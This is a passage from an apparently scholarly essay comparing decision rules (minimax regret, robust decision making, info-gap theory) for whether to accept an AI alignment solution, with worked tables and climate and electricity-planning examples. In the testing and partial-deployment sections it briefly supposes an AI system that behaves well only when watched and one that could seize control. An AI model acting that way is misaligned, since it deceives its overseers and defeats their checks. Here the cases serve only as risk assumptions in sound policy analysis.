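Unlike maximin, minimax regret includes the loss from waiting. For any waiting value *r*, accepting has a maximum regret of *r* and rejecting has a maximum regret of 100 − *r*. Minimax regret therefore favours accepting if *r* is below 50, while maximin favours rejecting whenever *r* is above 0. Maximising expected utility with *p* at 50 percent would lead to the same choices as minimax regret, because accepting would then be worth 50. So a decision-maker who uses minimax regret to avoid probabilities ends up acting as if the chance of failure were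 50 percent, which is ten times the median estimate of overall risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Regret over a set of probabilities

A decision-maker who can limit *p* to a set can work out the regret at each probability in it. At a given *p*, accepting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) and rejecting is worth *r*. Let *b* be the break-even probability. When *p* is above *b*, accepting falls short of rejecting by 100 × (*p* − *b*), which is largest at the top of the set. When *p* is below *b*, rejecting falls short of accepting by 100 × (*b* − *p*), which is largest at the bottom. The rule accepts if the larger shortfall belongs to rejecting:

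highest *p* − *b* < *b* − lowest *p*

This rearranges to:

(lowest *p* + highest *p*) / 2 < *b*

The left-hand side is the arithmetic midpoint of the set. With two options, minimax regret therefore ranks the options the same way as expected utility with *p* at the midpoint.

| | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 7.5% | 25% |
| Maximum regret of accepting | 5 | 40 |
| Maximum regret of rejecting | 10 | 10 |
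| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give the same derivation for a doctor who must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment but knows only a range for the chance of illness. Manski first published this derivation in 2018. Their table is the same as the accept-or-reject table except for its scale, with surveillance in place of accepting.

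A change of one percentage point counts equally at either end of the set, but experts who disagree by factors of a thousand disagree mostly about very small numbers. Lowering the bottom of the narrow set from 0.01 percent to one in a billion raises the regret of rejecting from 9.99 to almost exactly 10. Raising the bottom a hundredfold, to 1 percent, reduces that regret to 9, and the rule still accepts. But if the top rises from 15 to just over 20 percent, the rule rejects. The verdict therefore depends on whether the highest credible estimate is nearer to 15 percent or 25, and most of the thousandfold disagreement does not affect it.

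Anyone who measures regret in points of value arrives at the arithmetic midpoint of the set, because each extra percentage point of *p* lowers the value of accepting by one point, wherever in the set it falls. The scores therefore determine the scale. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint of the wide set would be only 0.7 percent, which is why the arithmetic midpoint may look like the kind of arbitrary choice that people adopt sets to avoid.

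Minimax regret compares both options at the same probability, which also helps when waiting is dangerous. In the earlier examples, the chance *q* that waiting ends in catastrophe was either twice *p* or 30 percent minus twice *p*, and maxmin expected utility could not distinguish the two cases. On the narrow set, minimax regret accepts in both cases, but accepting could turn out to be a mistake only in the second. In the first case, accepting has no regret because it is better at every value of *p*. In the second, it has a maximum regret of 5, against 37 for rejecting.

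### Knowing the probability or knowing the outcome

The midpoint result compares the decision-maker with someone who knows *p*. We could instead compare them with someone who knows whether the solution works. The expected regret at a given *p* would then be 90 × *p* for accepting and 10 × (1 − *p*) for rejecting.

| | Maximum expected regret, narrow set | Maximum expected regret, wide set |
|---|---|---|
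| Accept | 13.5 | 45 |
| Reject | 10 | 10 |

The rule now rejects on both sets. When the bottom of a set is close to zero, the rule accepts only if the top is below about 11 percent, so it is hardly more permissive than maxmin expected utility, whose limit is 10 percent. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) combines regret with a range of probabilities in this stricter way.

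The milder comparison suits the doctor's problem. The chance of illness is a frequency among similar patients, which a large enough study could measure, but no study could determine which patients will fall ill. An alignment solution that the world relies on once has no such frequency. "Knowing *p*" would have to mean knowing the probability that well-informed experts would agree on if they settled their dispute, and there may be no such number. A decision-maker who doubts that it exists has a reason to prefer the stricter comparison, and so to reject the solution on the narrow set.

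### The case for minimising regret

Anderson and Zachary point out that plain worst-case rules can let one hopeless scenario determine the choice. If a rival may cause a catastrophe whatever the decision-maker does, maximin ranks accepting and rejecting equally, as in the earlier example with a rival. But both options have zero regret in that state, so it doesn't affect minimax regret, which still favors rejecting.

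They also compare the two rules by simulation, using three options, two equally likely scenarios, and six costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost gives an average cost of 0.343, and minimising maximum regret gives 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimising maximum regret therefore avoids most of the loss that the worst-case rule incurs by ignoring the probabilities, though a simulation with equally likely scenarios is little evidence about rare catastrophes.

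Manski values the rule because it measures how much the decision-maker's ignorance worsens the decision. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), Dominitz and Manski add that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state the decision-maker considers possible. On the narrow set, someone who accepts is at most 5 points worse off in expected utility than if they had known *p*.

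When a decision depends on a test, regret is the chance of making the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice. Suppose a working method passes a test 90 percent of the time, a failing method passes 5 percent of the time, and the decision-maker accepts only after a pass. If the method works, the regret is 10 percent of the 10 lost by rejecting it, or 1. If it fails, the regret is 5 percent of the 90 lost by accepting it, or 4.5. The maximum regret is therefore 4.5, compared with 10 for always rejecting, so following the test is better under minimax regret. Under maximin, it is better to reject whatever the test result, because if the method fails, always rejecting scores 90 and following the test scores an average of 85.5.

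Manski contrasts this with conventional hypothesis tests in medicine, which usually allow a 5 percent chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a good one, however large the two losses are. In the running example, those error rates would give regrets of 4.5 for wrongly accepting and 1 to 2 for wrongly rejecting. A decision-maker could lower the maximum regret by making the test harder to pass. This calculation requires knowing how often a failing method would pass. If the AI system behaves well whenever people are watching, a failing method may pass every time, and minimizing maximum regret again means rejecting.

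In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage also applied the rule to groups whose members want the same things but disagree about probabilities. Such a group can choose the option that leaves its most dissatisfied member with the smallest complaint. If one board member puts *p* at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 15 percent, the first thinks rejecting the solution gives up 10 points and the second thinks accepting it gives up 5, so accepting is the better compromise. But if one member puts *p* at 50 percent, that member thinks accepting gives up 40 points, and the board should reject. Savage considered the rule undemocratic because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or almost everyone does.

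### Accepting for a share of the population

A planner can sometimes give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. If the planner accepts the solution for a share *s* and rejects it for everyone else, and the results add up, the regret is 10 × (1 − *s*) if the solution works and 90 × *s* if it fails. The maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at a share of 10 percent, where both are 9. Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for this minimum as the product of the two options' maximum regrets divided by their sum, which here is 90 × 10 / 100.

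| | Best share to accept | Maximum regret when splitting | Maximum regret of the better pure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Narrow set | 67% | 3.3 | 5 |
| Wide set | 20% | 8 | 10 |

If each option could turn out to be better than the other, minimax regret always favours some split. Manski defends this as a form of diversification. In this table, expected utility gives no reason to split unless the two options have exactly equal expected utility, and maximin puts everyone in the option with the better worst case.

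The calculation assumes that one person's treatment has no effect on anyone else. This is reasonable for surgery, less so for vaccines, and badly wrong for an AI system that could seize control, because such a system may be able to cause the whole catastrophe even if it serves only a tenth of the population. If any deployment scores 0 when the solution fails, every share above zero has a maximum regret of 90, and the rule rejects the solution completely.

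Suppose that an intermediate option, deploying to a tenth of the population, scores 91 if the solution works. If the solution fails, the small deployment causes the full catastrophe with probability *h*; otherwise people contain the failure and the score is 90. The regret is 9 if the solution works and 90 × *h* if it fails, so the small deployment beats outright rejection only if *h* is below one in nine. Reducing the number of users helps little unless it also reduces the power of the system or gives people time to switch it off.

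The decision-maker could avoid this assumption by holding a lottery with a 10 percent chance of accepting the solution for everyone. The expected regret is again 9 in either state. But the benefit disappears after the draw, as it did with the coin toss between methods A and B, and few regulators could defend having risked a catastrophe on a lottery. The limited deployment described earlier does much better than either kind of split. It is worth 97 if the solution works and 88 if it fails, so its regrets are 3 and 2, assuming developers catch the failure in time.

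### How an unchosen option can reverse the verdict

Suppose conditions are bad enough that waiting is worth only 45. The maximum regret is then 45 for accepting and 55 for rejecting, so accepting is the minimax regret choice. Now someone proposes a crash programme based on the opposite theory of how AI systems acquire their goals. If the solution fails, that theory is right and the programme is worth 95. If the solution works, most of the effort is wasted and the programme is worth 20.

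| | Score if the solution works | Score if it fails | Maximum regret without the programme | Maximum regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 0 | 45 | 95 |
| Reject and wait | 45 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Crash programme | 20 | 95 | – | 80 |

With the programme available, the rule recommends rejecting the solution and waiting, even though nobody adopts the programme and the values of accepting and waiting are unchanged. The recommendation changes because the best possible score if the solution fails has risen from 45 to 95, which adds 50 to the regret of accepting in that state. Waiting's regret in that state also rises by 50, but its maximum regret is still the 55 it has if the solution works.

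Waiting is not the best option in this table under any probability, because accepting is better when *p* is below 55 percent and the programme is better when *p* is above about 33 percent. E-admissibility would therefore exclude it. Tossing a coin between accepting and the programme scores 60 if the solution works and 47.5 if it fails, which beats waiting in both states, so minimax regret never selects waiting here if the decision-maker can randomise. If the decision-maker can't, minimax regret selects waiting, even though nobody with a single probability would choose it. Anderson and Zachary give another example in which this happens.

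Minimax regret violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option should not change the choice unless the decision-maker chooses the new option. The violation can also occur when the decision-maker assigns ranges of probabilities to the possible states. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player called Ida whose probability for an opponent's move ranges from 25 to 100 percent. With four actions available, minimax regret leaves her indifferent between three of them. If one of the three is removed, she is no longer indifferent between the other two and has a single favourite. Maxmin expected utility never produces such changes, because an option's lowest expected utility does not depend on what else is available.

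Minimax regret can also produce a cycle when options are compared in pairs. Suppose there are three alignment methods and three theories of how AI systems learn. Method A scores 90, 0 and 30 under the three theories, method B scores 30, 90 and 0, and method C scores 0, 30 and 90. In a choice between A and B, the maximum regrets are 90 and 60, so the rule picks B. By the same calculation, it picks C over B and A over C. An agency that compares two methods and then compares the winner with the third could end up with any of the three, depending on the order.

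Anderson and Zachary worry most about manipulation. They study infrastructure planning, where firms propose the projects that a planner chooses from. They prove that if an option is the single best one in even one scenario, somebody can make minimax regret select it by adding another option with suitable scores. In the original table, where waiting is worth 90, a company that wants its solution accepted could also propose a reckless launch of a far more powerful system. Suppose the launch scores 200 if the solution works and −50, which is worse than extinction, if it fails. The maximum regrets are then 100 for accepting, 110 for rejecting and 140 for the reckless launch, so the rule accepts the company's solution.

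Another of their examples concerns two identical projects. Building an unnecessary project gives a regret of 3, and failing to build a necessary one gives a regret of 4. Either both are necessary or neither is. A planner who considers one project alone builds it, since 3 is less than 4. If the planner considers both together, the maximum regret is 8 for building neither, 4 for building one and 6 for building both, so the planner builds only one. This may be sensible hedging, but if a regulator judged two companies' alignment solutions this way, the result would depend on whether the applications arrived together.

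### Defences and repairs

The economist Jörg Stoye has shown that minimax regret follows from eight axioms, which replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Roughly, if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in every state, adding the new one cannot change the choice among the existing options. The crash programme is the best option if the solution fails, so the condition allows its addition to change the choice among the others.

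*Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this protects the rule from the decoy effect, in which people find a product more attractive after seeing a slightly worse version. For example, adding a second way to accept, worth 95 if the solution works and 0 if it fails, changes none of the regrets in the table. On this view, a new option is relevant when it shows that more was achievable than anyone had thought, and a person who cares about missed opportunities should respond to that.

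Dominitz and Manski offer a more practical defence. They want a rule that improves the results of real decisions, and they see no value in consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, a regulator faces one menu, and what it would have chosen from another doesn't matter. This is a better reply to the objection about inconsistency than to the one about manipulation. If companies help to write the menu, the regulator has to decide which proposals are serious before calculating any regrets, and that judgment may determine the outcome.

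A regret-based rule can avoid depending on the menu of options only if it is equivalent to expected utility. Anderson and Zachary prove this for rules that combine the regrets in different scenarios continuously and never count more regret as an improvement. If such a rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives with three or more options, it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed probabilities.

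They suggest instead measuring each option against the median option in each scenario, which makes it harder to influence the choice with one extreme proposal. This requires a fairly large number of options. With only two or three, a single proposal can move the median a long way, and in both examples above, adding the crash programme or the reckless launch reverses the choice made by the median version.

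### Two scenarios out of nineteen

Minimax regret doesn't require planners to assign probabilities to scenarios, but they still have to decide which scenarios to include, and that choice can matter a great deal. Anderson and Zachary show that if the decision is a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and the regrets rise smoothly on either side of the best amount, at most two scenarios determine the answer.

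Anderson and Zachary's main case is a 2015 report by Britain's electricity system operator, which used minimax regret to recommend how much capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The operator set the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt and the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsh winter or low output from renewables, and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme variations alone determined this figure. The other 17 scenarios, including all five main ones, could have changed a good deal without affecting it.

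The operator examined the issue in its 2017 report, found that year's recommendation robust, and continued to use the rule. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may be relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

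When applied to a set of probabilities, minimax regret has the same weakness as the other rules for such sets. One extreme estimate can determine the verdict, so someone has to decide which estimates belong in the set.

Dominitz and Manski propose making that boundary less sharp by giving each possible state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it belongs on the list of possibilities. The regret in each state is then multiplied by its membership. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so the decision-maker can change one without changing the others. Suppose values of *p* up to 15 percent have full membership and those from 15 to 50 percent have a membership of one fifth. The largest weighted regret of accepting is then 8, which is a fifth of 40, and the rule accepts on the wide set. If the higher values had a membership above one quarter,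 it would reject.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) attaches weights to whole probability distributions for a similar purpose. In both cases, people debate how much each estimate should count instead of which estimates to include. This may be easier to settle, because people can compromise more readily on a weight than on whether to exclude a colleague's view. Dominitz and Manski say they do not yet know whether decision-makers will find degrees of membership useful, and they plan to ask some.

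They also add a state for everything that nobody has thought of. Without describing this state, the decision-maker gives it a weight and limits how much worse one option could be than the other if it occurred. Suppose that accepting could be up to 90 points worse than rejecting in this state, and never better. On the narrow set, the rule then switches from accepting to rejecting once the weight exceeds about one in nine. People who fear unknown dangers can therefore make their case by arguing for a specific weight, but no evidence could show that the right weight is one tenth, which leads to accepting, and not one eighth, which leads to rejecting.

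### A climate study with 100 models

Researchers have tested minimax regret on climate policy because economists disagree about both the effects of warming and the cost of preventing it. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues applied the rule to six leading climate models. Dominitz and Manski now think such studies may be too optimistic, because all six models could be wrong and warming could exceed every forecast.

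Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of models in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested every path in every model and measured how far it fell short of the best path for that model.

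The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80 percent of the candidates. Warming along this path peaks at between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the model, with an average peak of 2.2°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. When the researchers gave the 100 models equal probability, the path with the highest expected welfare reached zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the path with the smallest maximum regret.

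Emitting too much was usually a far worse mistake than emitting too little. Paths that exceeded the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon had about four times the average regret of paths that fell short by the same amount, and their largest regret was about 15 times as high. Most of the extreme regrets came from one damage estimate, especially when it was combined with high-emissions scenarios. In that estimate, warming slows economic growth permanently, so losses build up over time, whereas in the others a hot year reduces income only in that year.

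Rennels and colleagues conclude that moving from expected welfare to regret leads to faster emissions cuts, but one of their own results casts doubt on this. The candidate path with the smallest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each model minus the path's own average welfare. The first quantity is the same for every candidate, so minimising average regret is equivalent to maximising expected welfare with equal probabilities. Yet the searches for these two goals gave dates 30 years apart, so the gap cannot be due to regret. A likelier cause is that the expected-welfare search could consider any path, while the average-regret search had to choose from 100 paths, each designed for a single model. When minimax regret and expected welfare are both applied to those 100 paths, each selects one that reaches zero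 emissions in 2050.

The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that minimising regret leads to caution, and the accept-or-reject table shows that it need not. Without probabilities, the maximum regret is 90 for accepting and 10 for rejecting, so the rule favours rejecting. On the narrow set, it is 5 for accepting and 10 for rejecting, so the rule favours accepting.

In their climate study, Rennels and colleagues fixed each path at the start and did not let it change as people learned more, which they name as a limitation. A real government that found warming worse than expected in 2035 could cut emissions faster, at some cost. But if accepting an alignment solution led to catastrophe, nobody could correct the mistake, so the assumption of a single, final choice is more realistic for accepting a solution than for cutting emissions. It is unrealistic for rejecting one, because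 people who wait can still accept later.

The climate models also contain few tipping points, and slightly higher emissions generally do slightly more damage, so a planner torn between two paths can choose one in between and expect an intermediate result. The alignment decision may have no such intermediate option, for the same reason that splitting the population may fail.

The largest obstacle to repeating the study for alignment is that nothing like its 100 models exists. Economists have estimated the damage from warming using decades of data on temperature and income, yet the most pessimistic of five estimates largely determined the result. For an alignment solution, someone would have to invent both the models and the scores, and whoever wrote the most alarming model that the others agreed to keep could determine whether the solution is accepted.

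## Robust decision making and robust satisficing

Every rule so far starts from a list of options and a list of possible futures, and whoever writes those lists can strongly influence the result. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, a method that consists mostly of writing and revising these lists.

Analysts usually try to agree on a forecast and then look for the option that suits it best. When experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, analysts may never agree on a forecast. In Lempert's method, they start with the options and look for the future conditions under which each would fail. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when uncertainty is deep, analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

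### How the method works

An analysis has four steps, which the analysts usually repeat several times:

1. List the options, the uncertainties that the decision-maker cannot control, a model that connects options to results, and the measures of success.
2. Run the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of values for the uncertainties each time. Each combination is one possible future.
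3. Find out what the futures in which an option fails have in common.
4. Change the options to deal with those conditions, or add new ones, and run the model again.

The model is exploratory, meaning that analysts use it to work out what follows from many different assumptions and do not treat any single run as a forecast. Planners were already writing scenarios by hand, but were commonly advised to use only two or three.

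In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate the method with David Robalino and Lempert's 2000 climate study. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon. Their model simulated varied energy users whose choices affected the economy and each other. They used data and theory to limit each input to a plausible range, then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the rest. They identified the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.

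They mapped which beliefs would favour each policy, so they did not have to decide how likely any of these futures was. Someone who gives at least a moderate probability both to severe climate damage and to markets being slow to adopt new technology should prefer the tax and subsidy together. People with quite different forecasts could therefore prefer the same policy. Finally, they searched the futures they had left out for cases that would overturn the result.

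### Finding where an option fails

The third step is scenario discovery, which analysts usually do with an algorithm called PRIM. PRIM starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one input, keeping the part where failures are most concentrated. It ends with a "box", a short description such as "high damage and slow adoption". A good box has high density, meaning the option fails in most of the futures inside it, and high coverage, meaning most of the failures are inside it.

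The limited deployment from earlier can serve as an example. It was worth 97 if the solution works and 88 if it fails, on the assumption that developers would catch the failure early. Suppose instead that they catch it with probability *c*, and that a failure they miss scores 0. The expected utility is then:

97 × (1 − *p*) + 88 × *c* × *p*

Suppose we sample *p* evenly from the wide set and *c* evenly from 50 to 100 percent. Waiting is worth 90, and limited deployment is worth less than that in 46 percent of the futures. One useful box contains the futures where *p* is above 20 percent and *c* is below 80 percent. Its density is 97 percent and its coverage is 75 percent.

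The box shows the developers that raising *c* is worth working on. If they could raise it above about 94 percent, limited deployment would beat waiting at every value of *p* in the wide set. The experts would then no longer need to agree on *p*, but they would need to agree that *c* is that high.

The percentages also depend on how the analyst samples the futures. If *p* is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, limited deployment is worse than waiting in only 8 percent of them. Far fewer of the sampled futures are bad, even though the boundary between good and bad futures is the same.

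Real models have many more inputs, so they can require too many runs. *REDS* (2019) reports that with few simulations, the boxes PRIM finds are largely random, and proposes a technique that finds better ones. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), a case study on green cities and stress, uses the boxes already found to choose where to run the model next. For AI, computing time would probably be a smaller problem than knowing what to put in the model.

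### From analysis to choice

Lempert and colleagues describe their method as a way to frame decisions, and wrote in 2006 that it does not determine the best strategy. Someone who has to accept or reject an AI alignment solution still needs a rule for choosing. That rule could be minimax regret, which Rennels and colleagues used to measure robustness, but the method's developers more often recommend an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

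A simple way to apply this idea is to treat each value of *p* in the wide set as a separate future and count the futures in which each option does best. Accepting does at least as well as waiting whenever *p* is 10 percent or less. Those values make up 81 percent of the set if we sample *p* evenly on a logarithmic scale, but 20 percent on a linear scale. Choosing the option that is best in the most futures therefore means accepting under logarithmic sampling and waiting under linear sampling.

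This rule is a version of the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. It is a form of robust optimising because it gives an option credit only where that option is the best available, whereas robust satisficing gives credit wherever the option is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice for cases where nobody can give meaningful probabilities. The decision-maker says what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

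"Good enough" can mean reaching a fixed score or coming close to the best option, meaning having low regret. Lempert and colleagues usually use regret but, according to Mogensen and Thorstad, do not say how low it has to be. The table gives the share of the wide set in which each option passes each of four tests.

| Test | Accept, logarithmic scale | Accept, ordinary scale | Reject, logarithmic scale | Reject, ordinary scale |
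|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the other option | 81% | 20% | 19% | 80% |
| Within 5 points of the better option | 86% | 30% | 27% | 90% |
| Expected utility of at least 80 | 89% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Expected utility of at least 95 | 73% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The winner depends on how the futures are sampled when the test compares the two options with each other, but not when it requires a fixed score, because rejecting is worth 90 whatever *p* is. If the threshold is 80, rejecting passes in every future. If it is 95, rejecting never passes, so accepting wins even on the ordinary scale, where it passes in only a tenth of the futures.

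So with a fixed standard, people don't have to agree on *p* to make this decision, but they do have to agree on whether 90 is good enough. Someone who would settle for 89 rejects the solution, and someone who demands 91 accepts it. The standard of 91 also makes the rule reckless, because it counts scores of 90 and 50 equally as failures.

### Do probabilities come back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad think the appeal of robustness comes from an intuition about best guesses. Suppose a board's best guess for *p* is 5 percent, and it accepts because accepting maximises expected utility at that value. This seems unwise if the evidence is also compatible with most values up to 50 percent.

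The same intuition counts against other rules for sets of probabilities. Maximality and E-admissibility let a single value of *p* justify accepting, and maxmin expected utility and the Hurwicz rule depend only on the ends of the set. A robust rule is supposed to depend on the values in between as well.

But "most of the values" has no meaning until someone assigns a weight to each part of the set. The figures of 81 and 20 percent come from two such weightings, which closely resemble the log-uniform and uniform priors from earlier. A decision-maker who believes in the weights could have used expected utility from the start, and one who doesn't has no reason to trust the percentages.

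Counting can even be worse than averaging, because it ignores how much is at stake in each future. If *p* is 0.01 percent in eight of ten equally weighted estimates and 100 percent in the other two, accepting is better in eight of the ten. But the mean of *p* is 20 percent, so accepting has an expected utility of only 80.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. Weights on a set are probabilities only if exactly one member of the set is correct. Many philosophers who defend imprecise credences deny that exactly one is, and think that poor evidence supports the set as a whole rather than any particular number in it. On that view, the weights measure how much of the set favours an option, not how likely that part is to contain the truth.

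They are not sure how persuasive this is. People who use these methods often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The answer also fails when the futures are concrete events. A rival either deploys within eight months or it doesn't, and an analyst who counts such futures equally seems to be treating them as equally likely. Even where the answer succeeds, it leaves open which scale to use when counting futures.

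### Why settle for good enough?

Starr's rule is both robust and optimising, although writers on robust decision making often present robustness as an alternative to optimising. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask what satisficing adds.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as a way to save the effort of searching. His satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. This reason doesn't carry over to robust satisficing, where the options are already side by side. The philosopher Michael Slote went further than Simon and argued that people may choose less than the best even when something better is freely available, such as a higher price for their house. Robust satisficing needn't imply that. It can rule out options that are not good enough in enough futures and leave the choice among the rest to other considerations, such as whether one dominates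 another.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing with an argument from voting theory, in which each probability in the set is treated as a voter. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election, where each voter casts one vote, in this case for the option with the highest expected utility. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, where each voter votes for every option it finds acceptable.

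Ordinary elections suffer from vote-splitting. In their example, 60 percent of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent want only a tax. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, with 30 percent for each version, and the tax alone wins with 40 percent. Waiting could lose to accepting in the same way. On the ordinary scale, rejecting is best in 80 percent of the futures in the wide set. If the list contained five slightly different ways of waiting, each best in an equal share of those futures, each would be best in 16 percent of the set, and accepting would win with 20 percent.

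With approval voting, if one way of waiting is acceptable in a given future, the others normally will be too. This matters because there is no natural way to count options, and an analyst can always divide a policy into several versions.

The protection is complete only if what counts as acceptable doesn't depend on the other options. A regret test doesn't meet this condition, because a new option can raise the regret of existing options. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed threshold. They add that whether an outcome is catastrophic doesn't depend on the alternatives. If a runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Likewise, an alignment failure would still be a catastrophe even if a rival would have caused it anyway.

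Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad understand this wish but give more weight to vote-splitting. They also admit a serious weakness in their own case. Approval voting may be better than giving each voter one vote, but other voting systems need no threshold, and one of those might be better still.

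For an alignment solution, it is hard to set the threshold without already knowing which option it will favour. Anyone who has seen the table knows that a threshold below 90 leads to rejecting the solution and one above 90 leads to accepting it.

### How wrong can the best guess be?

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another version of robust satisficing, called info-gap decision theory. It is meant for people who can give a best guess but not a probability distribution. They choose a standard, then work out how far the guess could be from the truth before each option might fall short. The most robust option tolerates the largest error.

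Suppose the best guess for *p* is 2 percent. If 80 is good enough, accepting meets that standard as long as *p* is at most 20 percent, so the true value can be up to ten times the guess.

| Required expected utility | Highest *p* at which accepting meets it | Error tolerated | Does rejecting meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 10-fold | Always |
| 90 | 10% | 5-fold | Always |
| 95 | 5% | 2.5-fold | Never |
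| 98 | 2% | None | Never |

Rejecting is more robust if the standard is 80, since it meets that standard however wrong the guess is, but only accepting can meet a standard of 95. The guess hardly affects the choice. For example, if someone's best guess is 0.05 percent, accepting meets a standard of 80 even if that guess is off by a factor of 400, but rejecting is still more robust.

The guesses matter more if waiting is dangerous too. Let *q* again be the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe, so that rejecting is worth 90 × (1 − *q*), which is at least 80 as long as *q* is below about 11 percent. If the best guess for *q* is 1 percent, rejecting tolerates an 11-fold error and accepting a 10-fold one, so rejecting is slightly more robust. But if we measure errors in percentage points, accepting tolerates 18 and rejecting only 10. Info-gap theory avoids putting probabilities on *p* and *q*,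 but it still needs a scale for measuring errors, and here the two obvious scales rank the options in opposite orders.

The best-known objection is that info-gap theory is maximin under another name. Thorstad, in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, attributes it to Moshe Sniedovich, who published it in 2007 and 2012. To find out whether accepting is still good enough if the guess for *p* is off by a factor of ten, we check the worst value of *p* in that range, which is the same calculation as maxmin expected utility on a set from 0.2 to 20 percent. With maxmin expected utility, the decision-maker chooses the set and learns the lowest score, while with info-gap theory they choose the lowest score they will accept and learn how large the set can be.

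The set is also built around the guess, which is awkward when experts disagree about what the guess should be. If one expert says 0.05 percent and another says 25 percent, a range around the first number may not include the second.

Thorstad does not dispute that the choice rule is familiar, but he replies that it is only a small part of what these methods offer. They also include ways to build a model, search for new options and decide when to stop, which are the hard parts of a decision under deep uncertainty. This is a good defence of robust decision making, where revising the options is a large part of the method. It is a weaker defence of info-gap theory when someone uses the theory only to compare accepting an alignment solution with rejecting it.

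### A standard of rational choice or a rule of thumb?

This reply is part of Thorstad's broader view that methods for deep uncertainty are heuristics, procedures that reach good decisions by deliberately ignoring some information. For example, info-gap theory separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones, but not slightly unsatisfactory results from terrible ones. That would be strange in a definition of the right choice, but it may be acceptable in a practical procedure.

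Thorstad can therefore answer people who ask why we don't just maximise expected utility. The best choice may be the one with the highest expected utility, but calculating expected utilities may not be the best way to find it. Under deep uncertainty, a full probability model can be extremely expensive to build, and it can fit sparse data too closely and mislead its users. Consultants often refuse to build one. Thorstad's example is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, whose planners had to protect London from floods for a century when climate models could not reliably predict local conditions. A wall that was too low could let historic areas flood, and one that was too high would waste billions of pounds.

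He argues that such methods especially suit large institutions. A government or company has the resources to do the modelling, has to combine many people's opinions, and faces high stakes. The same is true of a regulator considering an alignment solution.

A heuristic needs evidence that it works, though, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that there is very little for long-term policy. The methods are recent, and their long-run results haven't happened yet. Existing evaluations mostly examine how people use the tools and what they think of them. Thorstad is somewhat reassured that organisations developed these methods for problems like the ones they now face, as the oil company Shell did with scenario planning. But Shell could survive a bad investment and plan differently next time. Nobody has yet learned how to decide about alignment solutions from a serious mistake, and a rule that ignores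 how severe the bad outcomes are seems a poor choice for a first attempt.

The method is easier to defend as a way to explore the decision. Even a decision-maker who maximises expected utility, rather than adopting robust satisficing, could use the box for limited deployment to decide what to investigate next.

### Uses in AI policy

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions robust decision making as a technique for choosing under deep uncertainty, but calls its suitability for the most advanced AI "largely untested". It also describes the main alternative, cost-benefit analysis, as poorly suited to safety decisions with so much uncertainty.

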